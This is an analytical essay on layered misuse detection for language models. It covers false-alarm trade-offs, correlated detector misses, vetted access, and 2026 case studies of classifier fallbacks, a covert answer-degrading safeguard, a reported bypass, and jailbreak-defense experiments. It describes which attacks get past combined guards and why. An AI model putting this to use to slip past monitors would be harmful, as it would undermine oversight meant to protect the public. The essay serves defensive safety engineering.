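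Waiting for more evidence helps a great deal in principle. At a misuse rate of one in a million, the odds are still about 555 to 1 that a user flagged once is innocent. A second, independent flag of the same strength would make the odds about 3 to 1 that the user is guilty. But repeated flags on a virologist's account are rarely independent, so a company that bans automatically at two or three flags will mostly ban people whose work resembles misuse.

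Network security teams faced a similar choice. According to *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, hackers are such a small proportion of users that acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring the signals makes the detection system useless. The paper analyzes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond as a middle course.

OpenAI responds in stages to attempts to find child sexual abuse material through ChatGPT. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that the user first gets a warning, loses the flagged conversation and can't use ChatGPT for 24 hours. Repeated violations can lead to longer restrictions, and eventually to a closed account or a report to the authorities, so the severe and hard-to-reverse penalties come after more evidence.

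Results for OpenAI's new image classifier in the same field show that flags don't have to be overwhelmingly false. One company that tested it confirmed 72% of its high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, and at another, one flagged case in four led to a ban. OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones, which would almost double the precision. However, a reviewer can usually judge an image by looking at it. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may ask about a virus in exactly the same words, so a reviewer needs to know much more about the person asking.

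Reporting someone to the police needs the strongest evidence, because a mistake could get an innocent person investigated, and the company can't undo that by restoring an account. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no baseline for the number of referrals. A few hundred in three months is very few for a service of ChatGPT's size, which suggests that OpenAI reports only a tiny fraction of the people its systems flag. Nobody outside the company can calculate the precision of these referrals without knowing how many cases it considered or how many referrals were justified.

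## Who pays for false alarms

Setting a detector's threshold means trading false alarms against misses. The right balance depends on how rare misuse is and how much harm each kind of mistake does. The company sets the threshold, but most of the harm falls on other people, because a false alarm affects a user and a miss may harm someone who has never used the model.

### The cost rule

Suppose a detector has scored a request, and p is the probability that the request is misuse. Let A be the cost of flagging a harmless request and M the cost of missing a harmful one. Flagging costs (1 − p) × A on average, and letting the request through costs p × M. The company should therefore flag the request when

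p ÷ (1 − p) > A ÷ M

The left side is the odds that the request is misuse. If one miss does as much harm as 10,000 needless interruptions, the company should flag any request with odds better than 1 to 10,000, even if nearly everyone it flags is innocent. At a base rate of one in a million, a request passes this threshold if its score is at least 100 times as likely to come from misuse as from harmless use.

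M should include only the harm that flagging would prevent. If an attacker can get the same help from a search engine or a weaker model, M is close to zero and a correct flag prevents little harm. If flagged requests fall back to a weaker model, the attacker still gets that model's answer, so M is the extra harm that the stronger model's answer would make possible.

A fallback also lowers A. If a somewhat worse answer is a tenth as bad as a refusal, and M stays the same, the company should flag at a tenth of the previous odds. Users then get more false alarms, though each does them less harm, and it isn't obvious that they are better off.

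Nobody can measure M well for a disaster that hasn't happened. In practice, a company also responds to consequences that affect it directly, such as losing customers after too many false alarms or facing government intervention after a bypass.

### One false-alarm budget for all the layers

In block-on-any layering, a harmless request has to pass every layer, so the layers share one budget for false alarms. Suppose a company will accept false alarms on 0.1% of harmless requests, and it has four layers whose false alarms are independent of each other. If each layer has the same false-alarm rate f, then

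1 − (1 − f)⁴ = 0.001

and f is about 0.025%. Each layer can wrongly flag only one harmless request in 4,000, while a single detector could flag one in 1,000.

To stay within its share of the false-alarm budget, each layer needs a higher threshold, so it misses more attacks. Suppose a detector's scores for harmless and harmful requests form two bell curves of equal width. If it detects 90% of misuse at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, it will detect about 81% at 0.025%. Four such layers would together catch about 99.9% of attacks if their misses were independent, but only 81% if they all missed the same attacks, which is less than the 90% that one detector would catch using the whole budget.

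Each layer can have a higher false alarm rate if the layers' false alarms overlap. If all four flagged the same harmless requests, each could flag the full 0.1%. A cascade also avoids much of the problem, because a harmless request that the first stage flags and the second clears doesn't count toward the limit.

Covering more subjects also uses up the false-alarm budget. A cybersecurity classifier and a biology classifier both add false alarms, but someone asking about a virus usually has to get past only one of them. The other classifier protects against a different danger, so it doesn't strengthen the defense against this one.

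### Alarm fatigue

For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centers, where analysts monitor an organization's alerts, and interviewed 21. Participants described checking alarms as tedious work that can lead to burnout and make analysts less responsive to later alarms. The study was about perceptions, so the 99% in its title is not a measured rate, but its findings fit Axelsson's concern that staff lose faith in a device that is usually wrong.

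Most of the alarms that participants considered false were what the researchers call benign triggers, where the tool correctly detected a behavior that had a legitimate explanation. For example, an alarm about a network scan is accurate even if the organization's own administrator ran the scan. Recognizing scans more accurately would not prevent that alarm, because the analyst needs to know who is running the scan and why.

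Language model companies have the same problem with professionals. A penetration tester, hired to find weaknesses in an organization's systems by attacking them, may ask for the same code a criminal would want. If the company blocks the request automatically, no analyst has to deal with it, but the tester loses the model's help. Users can't adjust the detector, but they can switch to another model, as Hugging Face's team did during its investigation in July 2026.

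### Fable 5's wide safety margin

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone. It had limited its first model of this class, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of organizations that defend important software. New classifiers looked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts at distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's answers. Anthropic set the classifiers cautiously and sent flagged requests, including most of those about biology and chemistry, to Opus 4.8.

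Anthropic could have waited until the classifiers were more precise, but it later said that this would have delayed the release by weeks or months. According to the Fable 5 system card, it prioritized robustness and coverage to launch sooner, and planned to improve precision afterward. Biologists and security professionals therefore put up with more false alarms so that everyone else could use the model earlier.

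The launch tests give some idea of what the caution achieved. The cybersecurity classifiers stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on a set of offensive tasks, although nobody in those tests tried to evade the classifiers. An outside partner sent single harmful requests, both plain and combined with any of 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none. A bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, but UK AISI made progress toward one in a brief initial test.

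Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 0.05% flag rate of its January 2026 system, which is measured per exchange. If a detector flagged 0.05% of exchanges independently, a session with 100 exchanges would have about a 5% chance of at least one flag. An average over all sessions also doesn't show how often the safeguards affected any one profession. Someone who used Fable 5 mainly for biology would have triggered the fallback most of the time.

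Even Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before and called the release "super exciting," described the safeguards as "a little too trigger-happy for launch" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

### Safeguards that users couldn't see

A fourth new safeguard screened for people developing frontier language models, for example by building the infrastructure to train them. Anthropic was concerned about helping other developers build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Users were told when the other new classifiers switched them to a different model, but they were not told when this safeguard was triggered. Fable 5 would still answer them, but less effectively.

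In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz quotes the methods listed in the original system card. Anthropic could alter the prompt, use steering vectors (numbers that shift the model's internal state in a chosen direction), or retrain a small set of parameters. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

A major backlash began within hours. Goldman reports that Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, called the policy appalling, and former White House adviser Dean Ball called it "secret sabotage." By the day after the launch, Anthropic had apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8, like those flagged by the other classifiers. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

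The low share of traffic was a poor measure of the harm to users. Users who see a fallback can rephrase the question, try another model or complain, but those who don't know about it may rely on an answer that the company has deliberately weakened. Anyone who gets a poor answer on a related subject may also wonder whether the safeguard caused it.

Users don't know to complain about a false alarm that is hidden from them, so the company doesn't find out about it either. In the cost rule, the hidden safeguard raised A for users while making it look smaller to Anthropic.

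### The government's response to a bypass

The complaints so far were about too much blocking. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, three days after launch.

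According to Anthropic, the order followed the report from Amazon's researchers, who had gotten Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and its own Opus 4.8, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, even the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It concluded that the bypass had unlocked only routine defensive work, which the classifiers blocked out of caution.

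If that is right, M was close to zero, but the bypass still looked like a failure because it got the model to do something its safeguards were supposed to prevent. The wider the safety margin, the more harmless work a company blocks, and the more opportunities there are to report a bypass. The company then has to argue that what it blocked was never very dangerous.

Anthropic objected that if every company had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, releases of new frontier models would essentially halt. It still trained a new classifier, working closely with the government. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

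The new classifier stopped the reported technique almost every time, but Anthropic itself said this added little protection against serious attacks, since weaker models could already do the same work. Anthropic still had much to lose from another such bypass, because the first had left it without its best public model for nearly three weeks. The burden of the change fell on programmers, who faced more interruptions during routine coding.

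### What counts as a false alarm

Soon after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic explained which cybersecurity requests its classifiers should block. It sorted them into four categories:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding vulnerabilities that other models can't | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
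| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, analyzing malware, responding to incidents | Allow, though the safety margin may still block some |

"Dual use" means that attackers and defenders need the same help. Anthropic separates the two middle categories partly by what other models can do, which matches the cost rule. If many models can find a vulnerability, blocking Fable 5 from finding it mainly hurts the people who want to fix it. The boundary should therefore move as other models improve.

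A blocked penetration test is not a false positive by Anthropic's definition, because the classifier did what Anthropic designed it to do, but to an honest tester it is still a false alarm. It is another benign trigger, since the classifier correctly detected the activity but can't determine whether the person has permission. A company can therefore report fewer false positives while still blocking the same professionals.

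### Looser safeguards in August and September

On August 7, Anthropic narrowed the biology block. It had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts inside and outside the company for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. Biology fallbacks fell by 85%, so people could use Fable 5 to interpret lab results, understand symptoms or study biology.

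Professional researchers gained much less, because the classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic illustrated the difficulty using the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A request to isolate such a component could come from someone developing a medicine or a poison.

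The cybersecurity safeguards changed with Fable 5.1, released on September 1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* describes the 60% as a reduction in false positives. These measures are close if nearly all the interventions were false alarms, but a count of interventions also includes those that stop real attackers, while a count of false positives does not.

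Part of the reduction came from a policy change. Fable 5.1 lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code but still blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers often have only the compiled version while defenders usually have the source. Anthropic also retrained the classifiers to trigger less often on defensive work, such as fixing known vulnerabilities, but the safety margin stayed wider than Opus 5's.

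Commercial pressure pushed in this direction. Axios quotes Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, as saying the interventions were part of the reason his users wanted to rely less on Claude. This pressure works more slowly than a government order, but it comes from many more people and continues after an incident is over.

### What the looser classifiers let through

Anthropic did not publish how many more harmful requests got through after either change. Without that figure, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement for users came from weakening security.

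Raising a detector's threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Suppose another bell-curve detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless requests. Raising its threshold enough to cut false alarms by 85% would increase its misses from 1% to about 6% of attacks. A better classifier could achieve the same cut without missing any more attacks. Anthropic retrained its classifiers, so improved classification probably accounts for at least part of its reduction, but the size of the reduction doesn't rule out extra misses.

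The evidence it published for each change is uneven:

| Change in 2026 | Effect on harmless requests | Evidence about harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| New cybersecurity classifier, June 30 | More flags in routine coding, with no figure | Blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases |
| Narrower biology classifier, August 7 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Anthropic verified that it still "generally" triggers, with no figure |
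| Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards, September 1 | Roughly 60% fewer interventions for some users | Flags every example in a fixed test, and resists an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5 |

The evidence for Fable 5.1 is the best of the three. The classifiers flagged every harmful example in the fixed test. But a perfect score can't show how they do on harder requests, and the test doesn't measure how often such requests occur in live traffic.

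The test with an automated attacker is more demanding. The attacker is a language model without safety training that gets 400 calls to the guarded model for each task, such as encrypting a victim's files. It can detect when the safeguards block it, then go back to an earlier point and try something else. Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 in this test, which is reasonable evidence that the looser rules didn't make this kind of attack much easier.

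Trajectory Labs, an outside tester, sent more than 6,500 requests over about 74 hours trying to reproduce exploits for known vulnerabilities, and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, it obtained one by combining Fable 5.1's answers with a weaker model's work. Anthropic's policy allows most of what Fable 5.1 contributed, so a stricter threshold under the same policy would not have been the right fix.

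Another company, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 manual and automated prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan used an automated attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information on two, both dual-use.

None of these tests measures what the August change let through in biology, where the potential harm is greatest. Anthropic could estimate this by running the old and new classifiers on the same traffic, then having experts review a sample of the requests that only the old one flagged. The share that were harmful would show how much protection the change had removed, at least until attackers adapted to it.

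### Vetted access

The alternative to loosening the classifier is for professionals to prove who they are. Vetting lowers the odds of misuse before the detector runs. If misuse is a hundred times rarer among approved security workers than among other people who send the same requests, the odds that an approved worker's request is misuse are about a hundredth as high. Many of these requests then fall below the threshold, even though the detector is no better than before.

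Mythos 5 was available at launch only to the partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's program for defenders of important software. The company has since opened verification programs for the life sciences and cybersecurity. On October 6, it divided the second into three levels, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes:

- **Defense Access** covers work such as responding to incidents, analyzing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Individuals and organizations can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer in two days.
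- **Red Team Access** adds authorized penetration testing and exploit development. Only organizations can apply, for up to 75 users. The target is two weeks, but high demand has made reviews slower.
- **Specialized Access** covers authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids and the networks that banks use to transfer money. It allows up to 25 users per organization, and Anthropic reviews each application in collaboration with the US government.

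Fable 5.2, released on November 9, kept the same split between public and vetted versions, and Anthropic had recently expanded both verification programs.

Vetted accounts become a new target, because a thief who takes one over inherits its permissions. Anthropic therefore requires stricter security at higher levels. Even the lowest level currently requires multi-factor authentication and new access keys at least every seven days. The higher levels also require background checks and devices that the organization controls.

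These requirements replace some false alarms with paperwork, which large companies can handle more easily than small ones. A small testing firm without an industry accreditation or similar proof needs at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old to qualify for Red Team Access. A penetration tester who works alone can apply only for Defense Access, which doesn't allow penetration testing, even if the tester passes every identity check. Even approved users may be blocked from work that their access level allows.

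## Whether the layers miss the same attacks

Each extra layer that can block a request uses up part of the false-alarm budget, so it has to catch attacks that the other layers miss. How many of those it catches depends on how much the layers' misses overlap, and nobody can work out that overlap from the layers' separate detection rates.

### Two detectors in two arrangements

Suppose two detectors each catch 95% of attacks and their misses are independent. In block-on-any layering, an attack gets through only if both detectors miss it. This happens to 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of attacks, so the pair catches 99.75%. In an escalation cascade, both detectors have to flag the attack, so the pair catches only 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%.

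| Overlap between the misses | Attacks that both miss | Block-on-any catches | Cascade catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| Independent | 0.25% | 99.75% | 90.25% |
| Complete | 5% | 95% | 95% |

If m is the share of attacks that both detectors miss, block-on-any layering catches 1 − m of attacks and the cascade catches 0.9 + m. Overlapping misses therefore make block-on-any layering less effective, and if both detectors miss exactly the same attacks, the second adds nothing. Overlap slightly helps a cascade, because a miss by either detector lets an attack through, so fewer attacks get through when both miss the same ones.

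A cascade can never catch more attacks than its weaker stage would alone. If the first stage catches 99% of attacks and the second catches 95%, the cascade catches between 94% and 95%, however much the misses overlap.

The second stage can't catch the 1% of attacks that the first stage misses. The model's trained refusals might stop some of them, but only if the model doesn't have the same blind spot. Overlap therefore matters much more between the cascade and the layers outside it than between the cascade's own stages.

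### Why separately built detectors share misses

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. To protect a critical system against bugs, they had several teams write the same program separately, ran all the versions, and used the majority answer. If two versions each failed once in 1,000 runs and their failures were independent, both would fail on the same run only once in a million.

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed that this estimate is generally too optimistic, even if the teams never speak to each other, because some inputs are harder than others. They defined θ(x) as the share of programmers whose program would fail on input x. For detectors, x is an attack and θ(x) is the chance that a detector built by a given process will miss it.

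For any one attack, two separately built detectors miss independently, so the chance that both miss is θ(x)². Averaging this over all attacks gives

chance that both miss = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The squared average is what we would expect if the layers failed independently. The variance measures how much attacks differ in how hard they are to detect. It is never negative, and it is zero only if every attack that might occur is equally hard to detect, which is very unlikely.

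Suppose that 95% of attacks are easy, and a detector misses 1% of them. The other 5% are hard, and it misses 90% of those. The detector's overall miss rate is 5.45%, so independence predicts that two such detectors would both miss 0.3% of attacks. The true figure is

0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.9² ≈ 4.1%

Adding the second detector therefore reduces misses only from 5.45% to about 4.1%, and a third detector of the same kind would reduce them to about 3.6%. If one detector misses an attack, the other has a 74% chance of missing it too, because the attack is probably hard to detect.

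The variance is difficult to estimate in practice. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* (Popov and Littlewood, 2004) calls the model essentially conceptual for this reason. The model shows the direction of the error, but a company can't use it to calculate how much protection it will get without knowing how hard different attacks are.

### An attacker who chooses the hard kind

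Eckhardt and Lee assumed that inputs arrive at random, with the frequencies of normal use, but an attacker can choose which inputs to send. Someone who uses only the hard kind of attack in the example gets past both detectors 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9). The two detectors would let through only one in 10,000 of the easy kind. Adding detectors would reduce the share of hard attacks that get through to 73% with three and 35% with ten.

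The average miss rate of 4.1% is therefore a poor guide to what a skilled attacker could do, because the attacker has no reason to use the mix of attacks it was measured on. If the attacker can find out which kind of attack gets through most often, the miss rate for that kind is more relevant.

Some security specialists have objected to using probabilities at all, because attacks are deliberate. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, reply that the defender still doesn't know what attackers will do or when one will next succeed. But they agree that once someone discovers a hole, intruders may exploit it intensively until the defender fixes it. An average over many kinds of attack is most useful before anyone discovers such a hole.

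### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor.

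The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program so that shared tests wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on the same million random cases and compared its results with those of a version they trusted.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases.

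A second program was still very useful. Averaged over all 351 possible pairs, both programs failed on about 13 cases in a million, while a single program failed on about 700. If a correct answer from either program had been enough, adding the second would have prevented about 98% of the failures. If the programs had failed independently, both would have failed on about 0.4 cases in a million, so a designer who assumed independence would have underestimated the risk of joint failure by a factor of more than 30.

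About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, the programs had to determine whether three points lay on a straight line, which is true if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The students hadn't copied from each other, but they had found the same parts of the problem difficult.

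Some supporters of this way of building software disputed the result, arguing that better development practices could make failures independent. Knight and Leveson themselves warned that they had tested only one application and that their result didn't show the method to be useless. For detectors, the experiment matters mainly because it shows that programs developed separately can still make the same mistakes. It probably understates the problem for systems under attack, because nobody was looking for inputs that would make several programs fail. An attacker who knew about the 180-degree fault could have triggered it every time.

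### Choosing detectors with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to detectors that come from the same development process. In 1989, Bev Littlewood and D. R. Miller extended it to different processes, for which an attack that is hard for one detector may be easy for another. Littlewood and Strigini apply the extended version to intrusion detection:

chance that both miss = (average miss rate of A × average miss rate of B) + covariance

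The covariance is positive if A and B tend to miss the same attacks. It can in principle be negative, if each detector tends to catch what the other misses, and the pair then does better than independence predicts.

The invented figures below show how much it can matter which detectors are paired. Detectors A and B recognize disguised answers well but disguised requests poorly, while C does the reverse.

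| Kind of attack | Share of attacks | A misses | B misses | C misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 90% | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Disguised request | 5% | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| Disguised answer | 5% | 5% | 5% | 80% |
| All attacks | 100% | 5.2% | 5.2% | 8.8% |

C has the worst overall miss rate, so a company that bought the two best detectors would choose A and B. If misses are independent within each kind of attack, A and B together miss 3.2% of attacks, while A and C together miss about 0.4%. The difference is even larger if the attacker chooses the kind of attack. Disguised requests get past both A and B 64% of the time, but no kind in the table gets past both A and C more than 4% of the time.

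Misses may not be independent within each kind of attack, since some disguised requests are harder to recognize than others. Littlewood and Strigini give an upper limit that doesn't need this assumption: for each kind of attack, a pair can't miss more than its better detector misses alone. For A and C, the limit is

0.9 × 1% + 0.05 × 5% + 0.05 × 5% = 1.4%

This is still far better than either detector alone. The earlier minimum of 92% for the filters GradSafe and InjecGuard came from the same reasoning. Those two filters had very different weaknesses in the tests by Xin and colleagues.

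To calculate any of this, a company needs miss rates for each kind of attack. Littlewood and Strigini complain that evaluations of intrusion detectors often reported only averages, and they recommend breaking results down by kind of attack and by conditions such as the volume of network traffic. For a language model, conversation length might be a similar condition, because a very long conversation could make several detectors less accurate at once.

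They also distinguish three ways of making layers differ:

- **Separation** keeps the layers from sharing causes of failure, for instance by having different teams build them.
- **Forced diversity** requires the layers to work in different ways, in the hope that they will then have different weaknesses.
- **Tailored diversity** makes each layer especially strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others.

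OpenAI's separate training of Astra's refusals and its classifiers is mainly an example of separation. Combining a text classifier with an activation probe is an example of forced diversity. Tailored diversity is the most promising, but it requires a company to know what its existing layers miss and to update that knowledge as attackers change their methods.

Littlewood and Strigini found that security papers often described how a system's parts differed without measuring whether they failed differently. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't measure this either. Their equations also assume a fixed list of attacks. In the example above, an attacker might disguise both the request and the answer, and the table doesn't show how often that combination would get past A and C.

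### Training the layers on the same attacks

Popov and Littlewood studied another way separate programs become alike. In their model, engineers test two programs and fix every fault the tests reveal. If both programs go through the same tests, they are left with the same faults. Two programs built by the same process will then fail together more often, on average, than if each had gone through its own tests. Training a detector on known attacks has a similar effect, since the detector learns to catch those attacks but may still miss others.

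Suppose a training set has a 50% chance of including a certain kind of attack, and a detector always catches that attack if its training set includes it and never does otherwise. If two detectors have separate training sets, there is a 25% chance that both miss the attack. If they share one set, the chance is 50%, the same as for a single detector.

A company still has reason to give both detectors all its good examples. If it trains both on the two sets combined, the chance that both miss the attack is again 25%, and each detector is better than before. Popov and Littlewood similarly conclude that when tests take a lot of work to write but little to run, it may be best to run all of them on both programs. In the detector example, however, one detector trained on the combined data would do just as well as two, so a company shouldn't count the second as extra protection.

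Companies also need to be careful about how they find missed attacks. Popov and Littlewood discuss back-to-back testing, in which engineers run two programs on the same inputs and investigate only when the answers differ. In the worst case, where programs that fail together always give the same wrong answer, this improves each program but not the pair, because it reveals a program's failures only on inputs that the other program handles correctly.

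The equivalent for a company would be to examine the exchanges that only one of two detectors flags, then retrain the one that missed them. Both detectors' measured performance would improve, but the attacks that got past both would remain undetected. Red-teaming can find some of those, because a successful attacker has the harmful answer as proof.

### Overlap among security products

Boggs, Du and Stolfo, researchers at Columbia University, have tried to measure overlap directly in ordinary computer security. Their paper, *Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth*, points out that organizations choose their layers using best practices and reviews of single products, neither of which shows how much a new product would add to those already in place. In the earlier example with easy and hard attacks, a review of the second detector alone would report that it catches 94.55% of attacks,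 but adding it to the first raises the combined detection rate by only 1.4 percentage points.

Security products are hard to compare because they examine different things. An email filter examines messages, a network detector examines traffic, and antivirus software examines files. Boggs and colleagues studied drive-by downloads, in which a website infects a visitor's computer. They linked the email, traffic and files from each attack so they could determine which products had caught the same one.

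*Towards Practical Measures of Security* describes an experiment of this kind with more than 40 products, using real attacks that criminals had sent in untargeted spam. Some of the products were redundant and others complementary, which supports using several layers but choosing them carefully. Columbia University IDS Lab's *Security Metrics* dates the drive-by download data to spring 2012, so the results can't help anyone choose a product today. The senders were also trying to reach as many people as possible, not to get past a particular organization's combination of products.

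### A probe and a text classifier

Cunningham and colleagues looked for a similar overlap in detectors for language models, using about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers tried to get information about weapons. None of the red-teamers had contributed to the detectors' training data. The team compared an activation probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with two text classifiers of different sizes, setting each to refuse 0.1% of conversations in the WildChat collection.

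The probe's ranking of these exchanges from least to most suspicious had a relatively low correlation with the larger text classifier's ranking. The team takes this as a sign that the probe's errors are more independent of the larger classifier's than a second text classifier's would be.

This is encouraging, but comparing complete rankings gives only indirect evidence about misses. The best version of the probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, or roughly 100 if that is a share of all 7,000. Two detectors could give their lowest scores to the same 100 exchanges and rank the other 6,900 in unrelated ways. They would then miss the same 100 attacks, yet their rank correlation would be only about 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings.

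A better sign that the misses differ is that the probe and the larger text classifier, with their scores averaged, let through fewer attacks than either did alone at the same refusal rate on WildChat. Averaging the two text classifiers' scores helped much less, although it required more computing power. The team chose the weights that gave the best result on the test data, which slightly inflates the result. This probably matters little, because equal weights did almost as well.

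The two detectors are also not fully independent. Both learned from the same kind of generated examples, and another text classifier, a version of Claude Sonnet 4, labeled the probe's training data. If that classifier mislabeled some kind of harmful exchange as harmless, the probe could have learned the same mistake. The team got similar performance with labels from its original data, but those labels came from the process that produced the text classifiers' training examples.

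Above all, the exchanges were recorded while red-teamers attacked other systems, so nobody had designed an attack to get past this probe and this classifier together. The test shows that two different detectors can catch some of each other's misses on attacks people have already tried, but not how hard it would be to find a new attack that both would miss. Anthropic's live red-teaming of the finished system is better evidence on that question, but it can't show how much of the system's strength came from using different detectors.

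### Combining defenses at several stages

Luo and Han (2026) believe their paper, *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, is the first systematic study of combined jailbreak defenses. Despite the paper's name, they combine guards using block-on-any layering. They began with 19 attacks and 15 defenses, then tested the most promising defenses against five of the attacks.

In most of the tests, the guarded models were Vicuna and GPT-3.5, two old models that are easy to jailbreak. Each attack tried to get harmful answers to 100 questions, with 5 to 80 attempts per question depending on the kind of attack. Luo and Han counted a question as answered if any attempt succeeded. The table gives the number of questions Vicuna answered, then the number GPT-3.5 answered.

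| Attack | No defense | Two input guards | Three output guards | All five guards | All five guards and a safety reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 3 / 1 | 2 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| DSN | 93 / 94 | 16 / 14 | 7 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 |
| Refusal Suppression | 94 / 92 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| SequentialBreak | 100 / 100 | 19 / 21 | 53 / 51 | 19 / 15 | 5 / 6 |
| ReNeLLM | 91 / 95 | 48 / 50 | 4 / 2 | 1 / 1 | 5 / 7 |

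Differences of a few questions mean little. An extra guard can't let more attacks through, for example, but the attack called Adaptive did slightly better against five guards than against two. (The name comes from the original attack. Luo and Han used a fixed version that didn't adjust to the defenses.)

The three output guards were Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and GuardReasoner, all language models that read the request together with the answer. They reduced the success rate of the five attacks by 86.7% on average. But SequentialBreak still got answers to about half of the questions, so the average greatly overstates the protection against an attacker who knows to use it. Adding a fourth output guard made almost no difference.

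These guards' misses overlapped much more on SequentialBreak than on ReNeLLM. In each round, Luo and Han tried every variant of SequentialBreak once. With WildGuard alone, 15.5% of rounds against Vicuna succeeded, and adding the other two guards reduced this only to 13.5%. If the three guards' misses had been independent, the success rate would have been about 7%. With ReNeLLM, the best single guard let 13.25% of rounds succeed and all three together let 1% succeed, close to the 0.8% expected if their misses were independent. The estimates for independent misses are rough because a round could contain several variants, but the contrast between the two attacks is large.

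One kind of attack is hard for all three guards even though they have different developers, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would lead us to expect. Nobody could predict this shared weakness from the guards' average detection rates.

Guards at different stages had different weaknesses. The two input guards, which read only the request, stopped SequentialBreak on about 80% of the questions but ReNeLLM on about half. When Luo and Han used input and output guards together, ReNeLLM succeeded on one question in 100, while SequentialBreak succeeded on 19 with Vicuna and 15 with GPT-3.5. With Vicuna, the output guards therefore added no measurable protection against SequentialBreak beyond that of the input guards.

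Luo and Han then added a simpler defense, a short text in each prompt reminding the model to behave responsibly. This reduced SequentialBreak's successes to 5 and 6. The reminder did very little on its own, and with only the input guards it left 17 and 16 successes. It seems to have worked mainly in combination with the output guards, perhaps because it changed the answers they checked. Luo and Han acknowledge that choosing the best defenses for each stage, as they did, might miss interactions between defenses at different stages.

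With all the defenses on, the most effective of the five attacks still got answers to 5% of the questions from Vicuna and 7% from GPT-3.5. The full combination reduced the average attack success rate by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, two newer small models. However, it also rejected about 8% of 250 harmless prompts designed to look unsafe, none of which the models rejected without the defenses. That could be too many for a company that can tolerate few false alarms, although ordinary traffic contains far fewer such prompts.

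Luo and Han chose these five attacks because they worked on undefended models. They note that this may leave out attacks designed to get past particular defenses. A real attacker who failed with all five could modify one or look for a sixth. The study is therefore good evidence that layers at different stages catch known attacks that other layers miss, but the remaining 5% to 7% is not an upper limit for an adaptive attacker.

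### Attacks on the whole combination

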